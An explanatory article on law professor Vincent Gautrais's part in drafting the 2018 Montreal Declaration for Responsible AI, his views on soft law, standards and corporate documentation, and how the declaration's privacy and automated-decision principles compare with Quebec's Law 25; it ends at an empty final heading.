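# Vincent Gautrais and the 2018 Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI

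## What was the Montreal Declaration, and what part did Gautrais have in it?

The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a set of ten ethical principles for people who build, use or regulate AI systems. The Université de Montréal published it in December 2018 after a year of public consultation. Vincent Gautrais was then a full professor in the university's Faculty of Law, director of the Centre de recherche en droit public (a public law research centre), and holder of the L.R. Wilson Chair in Information Technology and E-Commerce Law. He belonged to the scientific team that the university credits with writing the declaration.

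The declaration is soft law, a written norm that no court enforces directly, like a guideline or a code of conduct. In the reading notes at the front of Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the organisers call the principles general and abstract and give none priority. Where two principles seem to clash, they ask readers to treat the scope of one as the limit of the other. They say the principles are ethical but can be "interpreted in legal fashion", and they expect to revise the text as the technology changes. The organisers also wrote policy recommendations to go with the principles. The project's final report, Université de Montréal's *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable* (2018), explains that some of these recommendations require no change in the law, but that the legal framework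 would have to change in certain fields.

### From a forum to ten principles

The project started at a forum on the socially responsible development of AI, which the university and Quebec's public research funds held in Montreal on 2 and 3 November 2017. Travers (2017), in *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI*, put attendance at about 400. Law was on the agenda from the start, since the topics listed in Ville de Montréal's notice, *Forum AI responsible* (2017), included legal responsibility and respect for privacy, along with cybersecurity, health systems and city planning.

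At the close of the forum, the organisers presented a preliminary version of the declaration. Its full text takes up two pages of Université de Montréal's report on the deliberations, *Bilan des délibérations citoyennes de la Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable* (June 2018). It consists of a preamble and seven one-sentence principles based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The drafters kept the principles simple and uncontroversial to leave the public room to interpret and complete them.

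In the next stage, which the organisers called co-construction, citizens, experts and interested organisations discussed and revised a draft that academics had written. About 15 workshops drew more than 500 people between February and April 2018. The organisers' final report gives the same totals for February to October in one place and February to November in another, so it is unclear whether the 500 include people who came only in the autumn. Others answered an online questionnaire or sent in written briefs.

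Some workshops were three-hour "citizen cafés" in public libraries, open to anyone. Others lasted a full day and brought citizens together with specialists. In both, a facilitator gave each small table one of eighteen short stories set in Quebec in 2025. In one story, a judge orders probation against the advice of an algorithm that predicts reoffending but has no data on a new rehabilitation programme. Each table then named the ethical problems, picked the most pressing, proposed measures for 2018 to 2020, and wrote the front page of an imaginary newspaper announcing one of these measures.

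The final report follows one table through all of this. The table discussed a story in which driverless cars run in lanes behind barriers, and protesters on foot and on bicycles disrupt the lanes, knowing that the software will protect people outside the vehicle. After about 45 minutes of discussion, the participants voted with coloured stickers. They chose the risk of hacking, the risk that poorer districts would get worse service, and the loss of spontaneity and freedom in getting around. They did not choose liability for accidents, a common topic in public debate about such cars. Their front page, dated 13 March 2020, announced courses on driverless transport in Quebec's public libraries.

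In June 2018 the organisers published results from the first round. Groups at the tables had most often given priority to responsibility, then autonomy, then privacy. Every group wanted legal provisions, training for everyone, and independent actors to oversee AI. Participants also raised problems that did not fit well under the seven values, so the organisers suggested diversity, equity, prudence and transparency as possible new principles, with the environment as a further theme.

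The final report lists three partners for further sessions held in the autumn: a student committee of the Quebec research funds, a coalition for the diversity of cultural expression, and a public service union that held a day of reflection on AI for elected officials and staff of several union federations. Voarino (2018), the project's scientific coordinator, explains that the autumn activities contributed to the policy recommendations. The proposals included new ones as well as some repeated from the winter.

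The signing took place on 4 December 2018 at Montreal's Society for Arts and Technology, before about 500 people, according to *The Montréal Declaration*, a first-hand account in The Conversation. The declaration's ten principles cover well-being, autonomy, privacy and intimacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, the inclusion of diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. The principles contain 62 numbered clauses, whereas the preliminary version had seven sentences.

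Comparing the two texts gives some idea of what the workshops changed. Justice was split into equity and diversity inclusion, as the June report had suggested. Prudence and sustainable development are new, and also match themes from the tables. Transparency has no principle of its own, but much of the principle on democratic participation requires that people be able to understand and check an AI system's decisions. Knowledge lost its separate heading, and its points about critical thinking and propaganda moved under autonomy. It is harder to trace how the organisers got from workshop notes to this wording. They say they had no formula for selecting principles and weighed what the public seemed to expect against balance and coherence, a process they call deliberation.

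### The committees and the credits

During the consultation, members of the public asked the organisers who was writing the declaration. The answer depends on the document, because the project had several committees with overlapping membership.

Gautrais's first and clearest role was on the scientific committee in charge of writing the preliminary version of the Declaration. In a footnote to its June report, Université de Montréal names the committee's nine members: Yoshua Bengio, Guillaume Chicoisne, Marc-Antoine Dilhac, Vincent Gautrais, Martin Gibert, Pascale Lehoux, Joëlle Pineau, Peter Railton and Christine Tappolet. Bengio and Pineau are computer scientists, and Dilhac, Railton and Tappolet are philosophers. Gautrais is the only member with a post in a law faculty. The final report repeats the list.

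The credits page of the Université de Montréal declaration attributes the finished text to a scientific team of 18, which drew on the citizen consultation and on a dialogue with experts and stakeholders. The team included Gautrais and Catherine Régis, an associate professor in his law faculty who held a research chair in health law and policy.

The project's website, Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, lists Gautrais both on the scientific team and among the "consulted experts". Lehoux, a professor of public health, is also in both groups. The site lists three other legal scholars only as consulted experts: Pierre-Luc Déziel, a law professor at Université Laval; Daniel Weinstock, a law professor at McGill University; and Christelle Papineau, a doctoral student at the research centre that Gautrais directed.

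The final report has its own list of consulted experts, and the two do not agree.

| List | Gautrais | Régis | Déziel | Weinstock | Papineau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific committee of the 2017 forum | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Drafting committee, preliminary version | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Scientific team, declaration's credits page | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Scientific team, website | yes | yes | no | no | no |
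| Consulted experts, website | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Consulted experts, final report | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Named workshop participants, final report | no | yes | no | no | no |

The report's list of experts omits Gautrais but includes Régis and four other members of the team of 18, so the editors can't have left him off to avoid naming a team member twice. The only evidence that he was a consulted expert is therefore the website, which gives no subject or date for the consultation.

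People other than Gautrais wrote the reports around the declaration. Dilhac, who started the project and led the committee that developed the declaration, directed the writing of the final report with Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design, and Nathalie Voarino, then a doctoral candidate in bioethics. The university's repository credits the *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence* (2018) to the same three people. It lists their affiliation as the Faculty of Law, although none of them had a post there according to the report's credits. It would be a stretch to infer from this that Gautrais helped write the report.

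Dilhac and Abrassart wrote the part of the report on method, and Voarino has a writing credit on the part about the autumn. For the report's priority projects, Dilhac wrote on diversity and Abrassart on the environment, each with help from researchers named in the credits (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018). Gautrais is not among those researchers, or among the nine people who wrote the June report and the workshop stories.

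Gautrais's part in the policy recommendations is less clear. The eight recommendations cover matters such as the auditing and certification of AI systems, ethics training for engineers, and political manipulation of information. Lawyers could have contributed much to several of them. The audit recommendation, for instance, calls for expert groups to survey existing legal resources and find the gaps. On its website, Université de Montréal names Abrassart, Dilhac and Lehoux as leaders of the work on analysis and recommendations, and describes a working group of ten people "in collaboration with the experts". Gautrais may well have advised that group, but the website does not say which expert advised on which recommendation.

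The meeting records also don't show whether Gautrais attended. The city's notice of the 2017 forum lists no speakers, and he was not on the ten-member committee that planned the forum's scientific content. The final report's list of workshop participants does not include him, but it covers only people who agreed to have their names published, so he may still have attended. The account in The Conversation lists jurists, as a group, among those who took part in creating the declaration.

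The public record does not attribute any clause of the declaration to Gautrais or anyone else. The credits show that the university counted Gautrais among the writers at both the start and the end of the process, but not whether Gautrais wrote sentences, commented on other people's drafts, or came to a few meetings and approved the result. Teams of this kind usually include people who did each of those things.

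Gautrais is a law professor, but that doesn't show that he wrote the Declaration's legal-sounding clauses. One clause in the principle of responsibility, for example, holds people responsible if they authorise an AI system to commit a crime or negligently let it do so. Gautrais could have written it, but so could Régis or a philosopher interested in blame. Legal ideas also came from the workshops, where a table that discussed a smart refrigerator reporting to a health insurer proposed an overhaul of the Consumer Protection Act.

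Guessing that Gautrais worked on privacy is no safer, although the subject is closer to Gautrais's field of information technology law. The team of 18 also included Sébastien Gambs, a computer scientist whose research chair was in privacy-preserving analysis of big data, and workshop participants had ranked privacy third among their concerns. The guess is somewhat safer for the preliminary version, though it is still an inference from the membership list. Nine people produced its seven sentences, one of which dealt with privacy and people's access to their own data, and it would be surprising if they had not asked the only law professor in the group about it. The talks Gautrais gave in 2018 and 2019 are much better evidence of Gautrais's views on ethical principles and the law than any clause.

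## How did Gautrais think ethical principles should work alongside law?

On 21 June 2018, while the declaration was still a draft, Gautrais gave a 21-minute lecture at the Université de Montréal on algorithmic governance, the rules and checks that control decision-making software. *Gouvernance algorithmique* (Gautrais, 2018), the lecture's web page, lists 16 references. The first two are a short extract from the report on the declaration's public deliberations and the report itself. Both were published that month, so Gautrais used the workshop results within three weeks of their publication.

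Several other works on the list call for more openness about automated decisions, among them Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* and a report on algorithmic impact assessments from the AI Now research institute. But Gautrais also cited people who are wary of paperwork. He listed David Graeber's book on bureaucracy and *The Sarbanes-Oxley Debacle*, in which Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein attack the American statute that made listed companies document their financial controls. In an article on software contracts, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler asks whether more disclosure helps at all.

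Gautrais raised both concerns in writing from the same period. Roughly, Gautrais thought that a general principle can guide an organisation but does little until the organisation turns it into written commitments that outsiders can check. Gautrais wrote mostly about platforms, technical standards and contracts, so applying this view to a declaration of ethics takes some inference.

### Three levels of norms

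Gautrais gave his fullest account in "The Normative Ecology of Disruptive Technology", a chapter in *Law and the "Sharing Economy"* (McKee, Makela and Scassa, 2018), a collection about platforms such as Uber and Airbnb. The chapter began as a paper for a workshop in January 2017, ten months before the forum that launched the declaration, and its argument does not mention the declaration. In 2018 Gautrais also published an article with the equivalent French title in an intellectual property law journal.

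Gautrais thinks there are plenty of rules for platforms like these, from many sources, although people often say they operate in a legal vacuum. He thinks some of those rules get hardly any scrutiny. He also thinks the jurist Hans Kelsen's picture of law as a pyramid, in which each rule takes its authority from a higher one, has reached its limits.

In slides from 2019, Gautrais sorts the rules into three levels. Formal norms are statutes and regulations, such as article 1870 of the Civil Code of Quebec, under which a tenant needs the landlord's consent to sublet. Informal norms are guidelines, principles and standards. They include the technical standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and, by this definition, the declaration. Individual norms are the contracts, policies and procedures of a single organisation, such as Uber's terms for its drivers. The 2018 chapter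 classifies the rules slightly differently, with contracts as a separate category.

The levels depend on each other. For example, a statute may require "adequate" security for personal information without saying what that means for a particular database. A standards body or trade association then publishes a more detailed text. The company uses that text to write its own policy, which might cover who can open the database and how long to keep the records. An auditor can compare the policy with what the staff do. In a lawsuit, a judge can ask whether the company had rational grounds for its choices.

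Gautrais does not want the lower levels to replace statutes and courts. In the chapter, he says that statutes and courts have deficiencies, "but they work". Quebec's rental tribunal, for example, had little trouble applying the Civil Code to tenants who sublet through Airbnb. Judges and tribunals in several countries also looked past contracts that called Uber drivers independent contractors.

A new statute can work less well than an old one. Quebec's law on tourist accommodation covered rentals of up to 31 days, but it went by the length of stay advertised, so a host could avoid it by advertising a longer stay and then renting for a weekend. Gautrais cites a July 2016 newspaper report that the province's tourism authority had sent three notices of violation to users of rental sites and collected no fines.

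Gautrais is harsher on laws that governments pass mainly to show that they are doing something. He gives the example of Quebec's 2016 agreement with Uber, commenting, "What conceit." The agreement details fees and taxes but is extremely vague about transparency, innovation and privacy.

### The trouble with standards

On 6 May 2019 Gautrais spoke at a workshop in Rome on AI, smart contracts (programs that carry out the terms of a deal automatically) and distributed ledgers such as blockchains. UNCITRAL and UNIDROIT, two intergovernmental bodies that work on commercial law, ran the workshop. The programme lists Gautrais on a panel about general contract law (UNIDROIT, 2019).

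In *DLT, Smart contracts and AI in the transactional lifecycle*, Gautrais (2019) sums up the talk by saying that contract law is flexible enough to deal with automated contracts, so there is "nothing new under the sun" in that respect. He finds writing contracts about AI more worrying because of the way legal and technical standards interact, and because the parties may need new duties, such as those on transparency and governance.

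The slides with the three levels, *Algorithmic Governance: Contractual Perspectives*, probably come from this talk, since they cover the same subject. Gautrais presents standards in the slides as the usual tool for managing technology, but says that there are too many of them, that they conflict, and that they are too soft and not always efficient.

According to the chapter in McKee and colleagues, some organisations have an interest in selling their own standards, and certification and advice businesses depend on them. Gautrais calls the result a "bazaar", in which nobody knows when or why a government needs a given standard. People should also be able to consult the law freely, but a set of ISO standards cost 150 Swiss francs. Gautrais objects to this charge because such standards have political effects and govern people as well as things.

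Gautrais still thinks standards are necessary, and the Rome panel seems to have reached a similar position. UNIDROIT's *Summary of the Discussion and Conclusions* (2019) lists three approaches to future international work that the panel analysed: updating the wording of existing instruments, concentrating on liability, and a "mixed" approach that combined legal regulation with standards. The summary gives the panel's views jointly, so it is unclear which approach Gautrais preferred, though the mixed one is closest to his writing.

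Gautrais does not seem to think that new texts have been appearing more slowly since then. *Introduction* (Gautrais, 2024) describes an explosion of terminology in both formal and informal texts.

### Making organisations write things down

In the slides, Gautrais proposes four remedies: documentation by the organisation itself, sealed records that a third party holds, transparency as a contractual duty, and liability.

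Documentation is the main theme of the rest of Gautrais's work. In 2018 he and Christelle Papineau, another expert consulted on the declaration, published an article about it, *L'explosion documentaire*. In its full title, they call individual norms the new centre of gravity among norms.

Gautrais argued for documentation because statutes are too general to specify what each company should do. If the law instead requires a company to write down its practices, outsiders can hold it to that record. His example is Facebook, which agreed with the United States Federal Trade Commission in 2011 to open its records. At the platforms he studied, problems with data or biased algorithms became known only by accident, through an inquest or a leak from a former employee.

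One danger is that companies end up writing their own rules. Gautrais borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who likened digital data to the Greek *pharmakon*, a remedy that is also a poison. Company policies are similar because they can change how people behave, but in practice hardly anyone oversees them.

Gautrais also has doubts about audits, the usual answer. Citing Michael Power's book *The Audit Society*, he notes that auditors admit to providing "comfort" rather than evidence, and that many fear a bigger role in protecting the public would expose them to too much liability. Power also expected internal audits to become more important than external ones and the difference between the two to blur. An audit by a company's own staff is a weak check on rules the company wrote.

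Some of a company's rules are in its software and may never appear in a policy. Uber's pricing, for example, responds to supply and demand in each neighbourhood. The company also sends drivers messages encouraging them to work at certain times, although its traffic forecasts are not very reliable. Drivers have less information than the company and don't know how it calculates their ratings. Gautrais counts these calculations as individual norms too, and warns that they seem neutral because they look technical.

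Sealed records could help here, because a written policy is poor evidence of what a program did on a particular day. The chapter describes a similar technique, cryptographic captures that preserve a program as it was at one moment so that someone can examine it later. It also mentions software tests for bias. But Gautrais points out that a certification body that ran these tests would be doing work that usually belongs to the state.

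Transparency as a contractual duty has a different weakness, since few customers read online contracts. When Gautrais wrote the chapter, Uber's contract ran to 16 pages and Airbnb's to 75. He suggests pictograms for individual clauses and an audio version, which would also push companies to write less. He thinks having a dedicated government agency screen out unfair clauses in advance would be too complex for technology used across so many sectors, and a poor fit with North American habits.

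He is more hopeful that judges will review the content of contracts, though Canadian courts have a mixed record. In *Dell Computer* (2007), the Supreme Court refused to treat a long online contract as incomprehensible or abusive. Ten years later, in *Douez v Facebook*, a divided court declined to enforce a clause that sent users' disputes to California. Gautrais took *Douez* as a reason for hope, though it settled only which court could hear the case.

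Liability would strengthen the other remedies, since a company that may have to pay for harm has a reason to keep good records. But liability, too, depends on courts, and in the chapter Gautrais says that complex subject matter, references to technical standards and frequent expert testimony hinder judges.

### Where this leaves a text like the declaration

Gautrais did not apply these arguments to the declaration in the chapter, and he presumably thought the declaration worth having, since he sat on its scientific team. His arguments support such a text in some ways. Companies that write their own policies need a benchmark, and Gautrais wanted it chosen more carefully. He worried about benchmarks from trade associations and other bodies in which industry has a say. The declaration came out of a university project with public workshops and is free to read.

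In other ways the declaration has the weaknesses that Gautrais complains about. It adds one more text to the bazaar, and it is soft law. His complaint about the vague aims in the Uber agreement could also apply to the declaration's general, abstract principles. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Uber agreement was supposed to bind a company and the declaration was not. But a company can endorse a general aim in either kind of text without changing what it does.

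Suppose a bank uses an AI system to refuse loans. The declaration's principle of democratic participation supports the idea that people should be able to understand such a decision. On Gautrais's approach, the bank would also need a policy on what explanation a customer gets and who provides it, records showing whether staff follow the policy, and an outsider who can check the records. A court could then hold the bank to its promises.

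The declaration's organisers also saw that principles need follow-up, since they recommended audits and certification. In his chapter, Gautrais warns that audits and certificates may reassure people without proving much.

### Later work on data, consumers and Quebec's technology statute

In the years after the declaration, Gautrais applied the same ideas to data protection and AI. He did so most directly in *Assessment Model of Factors Relating to Data Flow*, a template he wrote with Nicolas Aubin for Obvia, a Quebec research network on the social effects of AI and digital technology. Providers can use the template to show how diligently they intend to handle data, by setting out their guarantees on matters such as privacy, transparency, security and fundamental freedoms. It comes with a form for businesses and organisations. Obvia says the template builds on a guide to good practice in AI,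 and its description does not mention the declaration.

In a hypothetical example, the maker of the smart refrigerator from the declaration's workshops might state under privacy that it sends no information about eating habits to an insurer without the customer's consent, and under security which employees can see that information. A customer or regulator could then test both statements against what the company does. This makes them more useful than a general promise to respect privacy, but the company still chooses what to promise.

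Gautrais also wrote a chapter with Ledy Zannou in 2022. Its French title calls for giving the principle of explainability legal value in digital consumer contracts. This principle, common in AI ethics, holds that people should be able to get reasons for what an AI system does. In Rome, Gautrais had raised the possibility of new contractual duties of this kind.

Gautrais cited that chapter in a talk on 9 November 2023. In the slides, *Quelques enjeux de l'IA face au droit de la consommation* (Gautrais, 2023), he asks whether the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to an explanation, and lists three academic articles whose answers are yes, no and maybe. He then points to Law 25, Quebec's 2021 reform of its personal information statutes, and to a federal bill, and asks to whom a company should explain its system.

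In the second half of the talk, Gautrais turns from individual consumers to collective control, criticising an individualist "dogma" and a resistance to collective approaches. The state could check AI systems before and after companies deploy them, and several institutions could share the work, because the same person is a consumer, a citizen and perhaps an investor. His example of a problem for community control is algorithmic discrimination, presumably because a customer who gets an explanation still can't see how the system treats everyone else. The slides do not mention the declaration.

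The same month, Gautrais finished a study with Pierre Trudel and Nicolas Vermeys for Quebec's justice ministry on how to update the LCCJTI, Quebec's 2001 Act to establish a legal framework for information technology. In *LCCJTI+*, Gautrais, Trudel and Vermeys (2023) list the many layers of legal, ethical and technical norms among the risks. They worry that states are losing control to industry, technical standards bodies and others that lack the same legitimacy. They also object that the law often leaves risk with users, who are supposed to manage their own data on services like Facebook but are not always equipped to do so.

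Gautrais and colleagues want proactive norms that keep up with the technology, which they describe as networked norms for a networked law. They don't ask the state to take over all rule-making. Their proposals include duties of diligence, obligations to assess and manage risks, and accountability for algorithms. They devote separate headings to UNESCO's international principles and to the Manila Principles on the liability of online intermediaries, but none to the Montreal Declaration. Several headings cover public participation in regulation, including one on the risks of poorly controlled participation.

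## Which of the declaration's principles have become binding law?

No Quebec or federal statute has enacted any of the ten principles in full. Quebec has binding rules that match some of the declaration's clauses on privacy and on decisions made by AI systems. Most of these rules apply in fewer cases than the clauses do, and some are older than the declaration.

The organisers never expected the declaration to bind anyone by itself, though they allowed for political and legal interpretations of its principles. In the reading notes, Université de Montréal addresses the text partly to people who write regulations and codes, and to politicians, whom citizens expect to set up a framework quickly.

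In testimony to a parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca, Dilhac said the declaration was non-binding but intended to guide technical standards, legislation and regulation. Dilhac compared it to the Helsinki declaration, a non-binding text on medical research, and said the next step was to turn its principles into industrial standards and human rights for a digital society. Dilhac also wanted companies to stop trying to write laws that parliaments should draft.

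The project's final report recommended audits of AI systems, with compulsory certification for the systems that public bodies use. *Les chantiers prioritaires et leurs recommandations pour le développement responsable de l'IA* (Voarino, Gagné and colleagues, 2018), the part of the report that leads up to the recommendations, notes that corporate codes of ethics relied mostly on self-regulation and that most certification schemes checked technical matters and ignored social effects, which may partly explain the proposal. Compulsory certification would need a law or a government order, and Quebec's personal information statutes don't require such certification.

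### How the privacy principle grew

The 2017 draft had one sentence on privacy, which stated that AI development should guarantee respect for private life and let users see their personal data and the kinds of information an algorithm uses.

The final version has eight clauses. Two protect personal spaces from surveillance, and thoughts and emotions from harmful uses such as moral judgements about how people live. The others are more specific:

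- People have a right to disconnect in their private lives, and AI systems should offer the option at regular intervals.
- An AI system must not build a profile of someone's preferences to influence that person's behaviour without free and informed consent.
- Systems that collect and store data must guarantee confidentiality and the anonymity of personal profiles.
- People must have extensive control over their data, and nobody may make access to a digital service conditional on giving up that control.
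- People should be free to donate their data to research organisations.
- Nobody may use an AI system to imitate a person's appearance or voice in order to damage a reputation or manipulate others.

Some of this matches what the public asked for. Gibert (2018), in *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus*, summarised 83 responses to the online questionnaire and about fifteen written briefs. Respondents overwhelmingly said that people should own their data and be able to erase it, though one thought data should be a national asset, like libraries or nature reserves. All agreed that people should know who receives their data. Several doubted that anyone can give informed consent to terms that nobody reads, as workshop participants had before them.

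The briefs probably discussed privacy at greater length than any other principle. Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine objected that the draft seemed to take data sharing for granted, because it covered what people could find out afterwards but not whether anyone should collect the data at all. The clause on extensive control meets that objection, though the drafters may not have written it for that reason.

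The request for erasure did not result in a separate clause. A discussion group at the Université du Québec à Montréal warned that anonymisation techniques were not yet mature enough to use without risk, but the final text still requires a guarantee of anonymity. Gibert's summary of the comments on privacy does not include the rights to disconnect or to donate data, so these probably came from the workshops or the drafters.

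### Privacy in Quebec's statutes

Quebec's two main statutes on personal information are the *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993), which covers businesses, and *Accès aux documents des organismes publics* (1982), which covers public bodies. Law 25 rewrote much of both. According to the law firm Fasken's *Act Respecting the Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector Annotated*, most of the new private-sector rules discussed here took effect on 22 September 2023.

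The law covers more kinds of profiling than the declaration but imposes weaker requirements. Its definition includes any use of personal information to assess someone's characteristics, such as health, finances, work performance or interests, even if no one aims to influence the person. A business that collects information with profiling technology must first tell people that it uses the technology and how to activate the profiling functions. The need to activate them suggests that they should be off by default.

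Consent must be clear, free, informed and given for specific purposes. However, people who provide information after receiving the required notice thereby consent to the uses it describes. If the respondents are right that nobody reads the terms, this is a fairly weak form of consent.

The law also gives individuals some of the control the drafters wanted. People can get a copy of their information, have errors corrected and find out which categories of third parties receive it. A business can't refuse goods or services because a customer withholds personal information, unless the business needs the information for the contract, the law authorises the collection, or there is reason to think the customer's request is unlawful. That rule dates from 1993, so the declaration repeated a protection Quebecers already had.

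Under the declaration, data systems must keep personal profiles anonymous, but the private-sector act allows a lender, for example, to keep a named profile for as long as it has a proper use for it. Once a business has finished with personal information, it must destroy the information, or may anonymise it and keep it for a serious and legitimate purpose. Information counts as anonymised if it is reasonably foreseeable, at all times, that it irreversibly no longer allows anyone to identify the person.

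On research, the declaration lets people donate their data, but the statutes let an organisation give researchers identifiable information without consent. A privacy assessment must first find, among other things, that asking for consent would be unreasonable and that the public interest in the research outweighs the effect on privacy. The organisation must also sign an agreement with the researchers. This is a difference of principle, because Dilhac had told the committee that even medical uses of private data should depend on individual consent.

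The right to disconnect has no counterpart in either statute. The clause on imitation partly matches article 36 of the Civil Code, under which some uses of a person's name, image or voice were already an invasion of privacy.

### Automated decisions and responsibility

The declaration and the law match most closely on automated decisions. Section 12.1 of the private-sector act and section 65.2 of the public-sector act impose nearly identical duties, and both apply only when a decision is based exclusively on automated processing of personal information.

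The table compares these and related rules with clauses from the principles of democratic participation and responsibility.

| The declaration | Quebec's personal information statutes | What the statutes leave out |
|---|---|---|
| People should know when an AI system made a decision about them | The organisation must tell them by the time it announces the decision | Decisions with some human involvement |
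| People should get a justification in language they understand | The organisation must give reasons and the main factors on request | People who don't ask |
| Authorities and stakeholders must have access to the code | The regulator can demand any information or document to check compliance | Access for customers and other stakeholders |
| Organisations must report errors, undesirable effects, security breaches and leaks | Organisations must report leaks and similar incidents that risk serious injury | Errors and bad effects that involve no breach of personal information |
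| A human should make the final decision where time and circumstances permit | People can put their case to an employee able to review the decision | Any duty to have a human decide |
| People who authorise or negligently allow an AI system to commit an offence are responsible | Company directors who authorise an offence under the private-sector act are parties to it | Offences under other laws, which have their own rules |

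The regulator's power to demand documents looks wide enough to include source code, although the act does not mention code.

Several of the declaration's clauses have no equivalent in these statutes. The statutes do not require an AI system to be intelligible to the people who built it, give citizens a say in the goals of public AI systems, or make chatbots identify themselves. The clause that only human beings can be held responsible for decisions based on an AI system's recommendations fits poorly with the statutes, which place most duties on businesses and public bodies rather than individuals.

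Another clause could work against them, because it treats blaming developers or users as unreasonable when a reliable AI system causes harm while being used as intended. Under section 12.1, a business still owes people an explanation, however reliable its software is.

### A refused loan

Suppose a Quebec credit union uses software to decide on small loans. The software rejects an application, and no employee reviews the application. (A bank would complicate the example because banks come under federal jurisdiction.)

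Under the declaration, the applicant should learn that an AI system made the decision and get the kind of plain-language justification a loan officer would have to give. The developers should understand how the system reaches its decisions, and authorities and stakeholders should be able to check the code. A human should also have made the final decision, since a loan application is seldom an emergency.

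Section 12.1 requires less. The credit union must tell the applicant, at the latest when it sends the refusal, that the decision was fully automated. If the applicant asks, it must also disclose:

- the personal information it used;
- the reasons for the decision, with the principal factors and parameters;
- the right to have that information corrected.

The applicant must also be able to put their case to an employee who is in a position to review the decision. Suppose the main factor was a missed payment that belonged to someone else. The applicant could find this out, have the record corrected and ask the employee to review the decision. But section 12.1 does not require the employee to change the decision, and it does not give the applicant access to the source code.

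If an employee reads the software's recommendation and approves the refusal, the decision no longer rests exclusively on automated processing, so section 12.1 does not apply. The applicant loses the notice that software was involved, the right to be told the main factors behind the decision, and the right to put their case to someone who can review it.

The applicant still has some protection, because other sections also cover human decisions. The credit union must use accurate, up-to-date information and keep it for at least a year after the decision. The applicant can get a copy of it and demand corrections. If the applicant asks, the credit union must disclose any credit report it consulted and confirm whether it based the refusal on that report.

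If the credit union puts a person in charge of the final decision, as the declaration recommends, the section that gives applicants an explanation no longer applies, which is a bit perverse. The declaration's clause on justification has a similar gap if read literally, since it covers decisions "made by" AI systems. An employee who approved every refusal without reading it might not count as real human involvement, but the act does not define "exclusively", so a regulator or court would have to decide.

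### Penalties

If the credit union ignored section 12.1 in the first version of the example, Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, could impose an administrative penalty. The maximum is $50,000 for an individual and, for a business, $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Commission must first send a notice and hear the business's side. A business can avoid the penalty by formally undertaking to fix the problem, if the Commission accepts the undertaking and the business keeps to it.

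The act also creates criminal-style offences, with fines for businesses of up to $25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The list of offences does not name section 12.1, but it includes disobeying an order of the Commission. A credit union that kept refusing to explain its decisions after such an order would therefore risk the higher fine.

Public bodies face much smaller fines, from $3,000 to $30,000 for some offences and from $15,000 to $150,000 for others. Neither group of offences includes breaching section 65.2, although the second includes disobeying the Commission. Public bodies face no administrative penalties.

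People harmed by a violation can sue under both statutes. If the violation was intentional or grossly negligent, the court must award at least $1,000 in punitive damages. Someone harmed by a public body's decision may also ask the Superior Court to annul the decision if it relied on inaccurate personal information and no other remedy is available. The body can defeat the claim by proving that it would have made the same decision with accurate information.

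### Did the declaration influence Law 25?

Similar wording raises the question of whether the declaration may have influenced section 12.1. In the declaration, justifying a decision means revealing "the most important factors and parameters" behind it, and section 12.1 refers to "the principal factors and parameters". The dates are also consistent with influence. According to the *Act to modernize legislative provisions as regards the protection of personal information* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2021), the bill that became Law 25 was introduced on 12 June 2020, eighteen months after the declaration, and received assent on 22 September 2021.

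Neither fact shows influence, because both sets of drafters could have borrowed from the European Union's data protection regulation, which took effect in May 2018 and also has special rules for decisions based solely on automated processing. Quebec's order of engineers had recommended the regulation as a model in its brief on the declaration.

The Commission's brief makes it less likely that Law 25 came directly from the declaration. The Commission pointed out that Quebec already had established privacy principles, and asked for risk assessments in advance, the strictest privacy settings by default and a named person in charge in every organisation. Law 25 introduced all three for businesses, but the declaration's privacy principle has no clause on any of them. The Commission also argued that self-regulation was not enough and that Quebec should update its legislation. It seems to have brought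 its own programme to the consultation.

Section 12.1 lets people see the personal information used to make a decision, which is closer to the 2017 draft than to the final declaration. The draft would have let people see the kinds of information an algorithm uses. Gautrais sat on the committee that wrote the draft, but this resemblance is not evidence that he contributed to the statute.

A minister, legislator or witness citing the declaration as a reason for the bill would be better evidence of the declaration's influence. The published act and its dates don't provide that, so influence is possible but unproven.

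### Other routes to legal effect

A principle can also affect legal duties even if no statute contains it. Article 1457 of the Civil Code requires people to follow the rules of conduct that apply to them according to the circumstances, usage or law. In a lawsuit, a lawyer could cite the declaration to show what a careful developer would have done. A judge would not have to accept that argument, and evidence that other developers follow the principle in practice would help much more than the text alone.

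Governments can also impose principles on their own organisations. In December 2025, Quebec attached the *Énoncé de principes pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, 2025) to a ministerial order, replacing a version from June 2024. Its twelve principles include transparency, explainability, responsibility, human supervision and sustainability, and they apply even when a public body buys its AI system from a supplier.

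The statement is broader than section 65.2 in one respect. Under the statement, public bodies should explain decisions, predictions and actions that concern people, even when a machine did not act alone. If a public agency ran the loan programme and an employee approved the refusal, the applicant would have no right to an explanation under section 65.2 but could still cite the statement.

Enforcement is weaker because the statement sets no fines and mostly gives examples of how a body could show that it complies. For the statutory duty, the Gouvernement du Québec guidance specifies what a public body must provide on request so that the person can understand the decision and the reasons for it. The ministry takes its definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and does not cite the Montreal Declaration, so the statement is an example of the route but not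 of the declaration's success.

A company can also bind itself by making a public promise. Section 41 of Quebec's Consumer Protection Act binds a merchant to its statements and advertisements about its goods or services, and section 219 forbids false or misleading representations. Signing the declaration may be too vague a promise to count. But if a company advertised that its chatbot always identifies itself as a machine, as the declaration recommends, a customer could check the claim and complain if it was false.

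Law 25 makes such promises easier to find, since businesses must now adopt policies on personal information and publish detailed information about them. This is close to what Gautrais wanted from written commitments. A business could include the declaration's clauses in its policy, but the act doesn't require this.

### The position in late 2026

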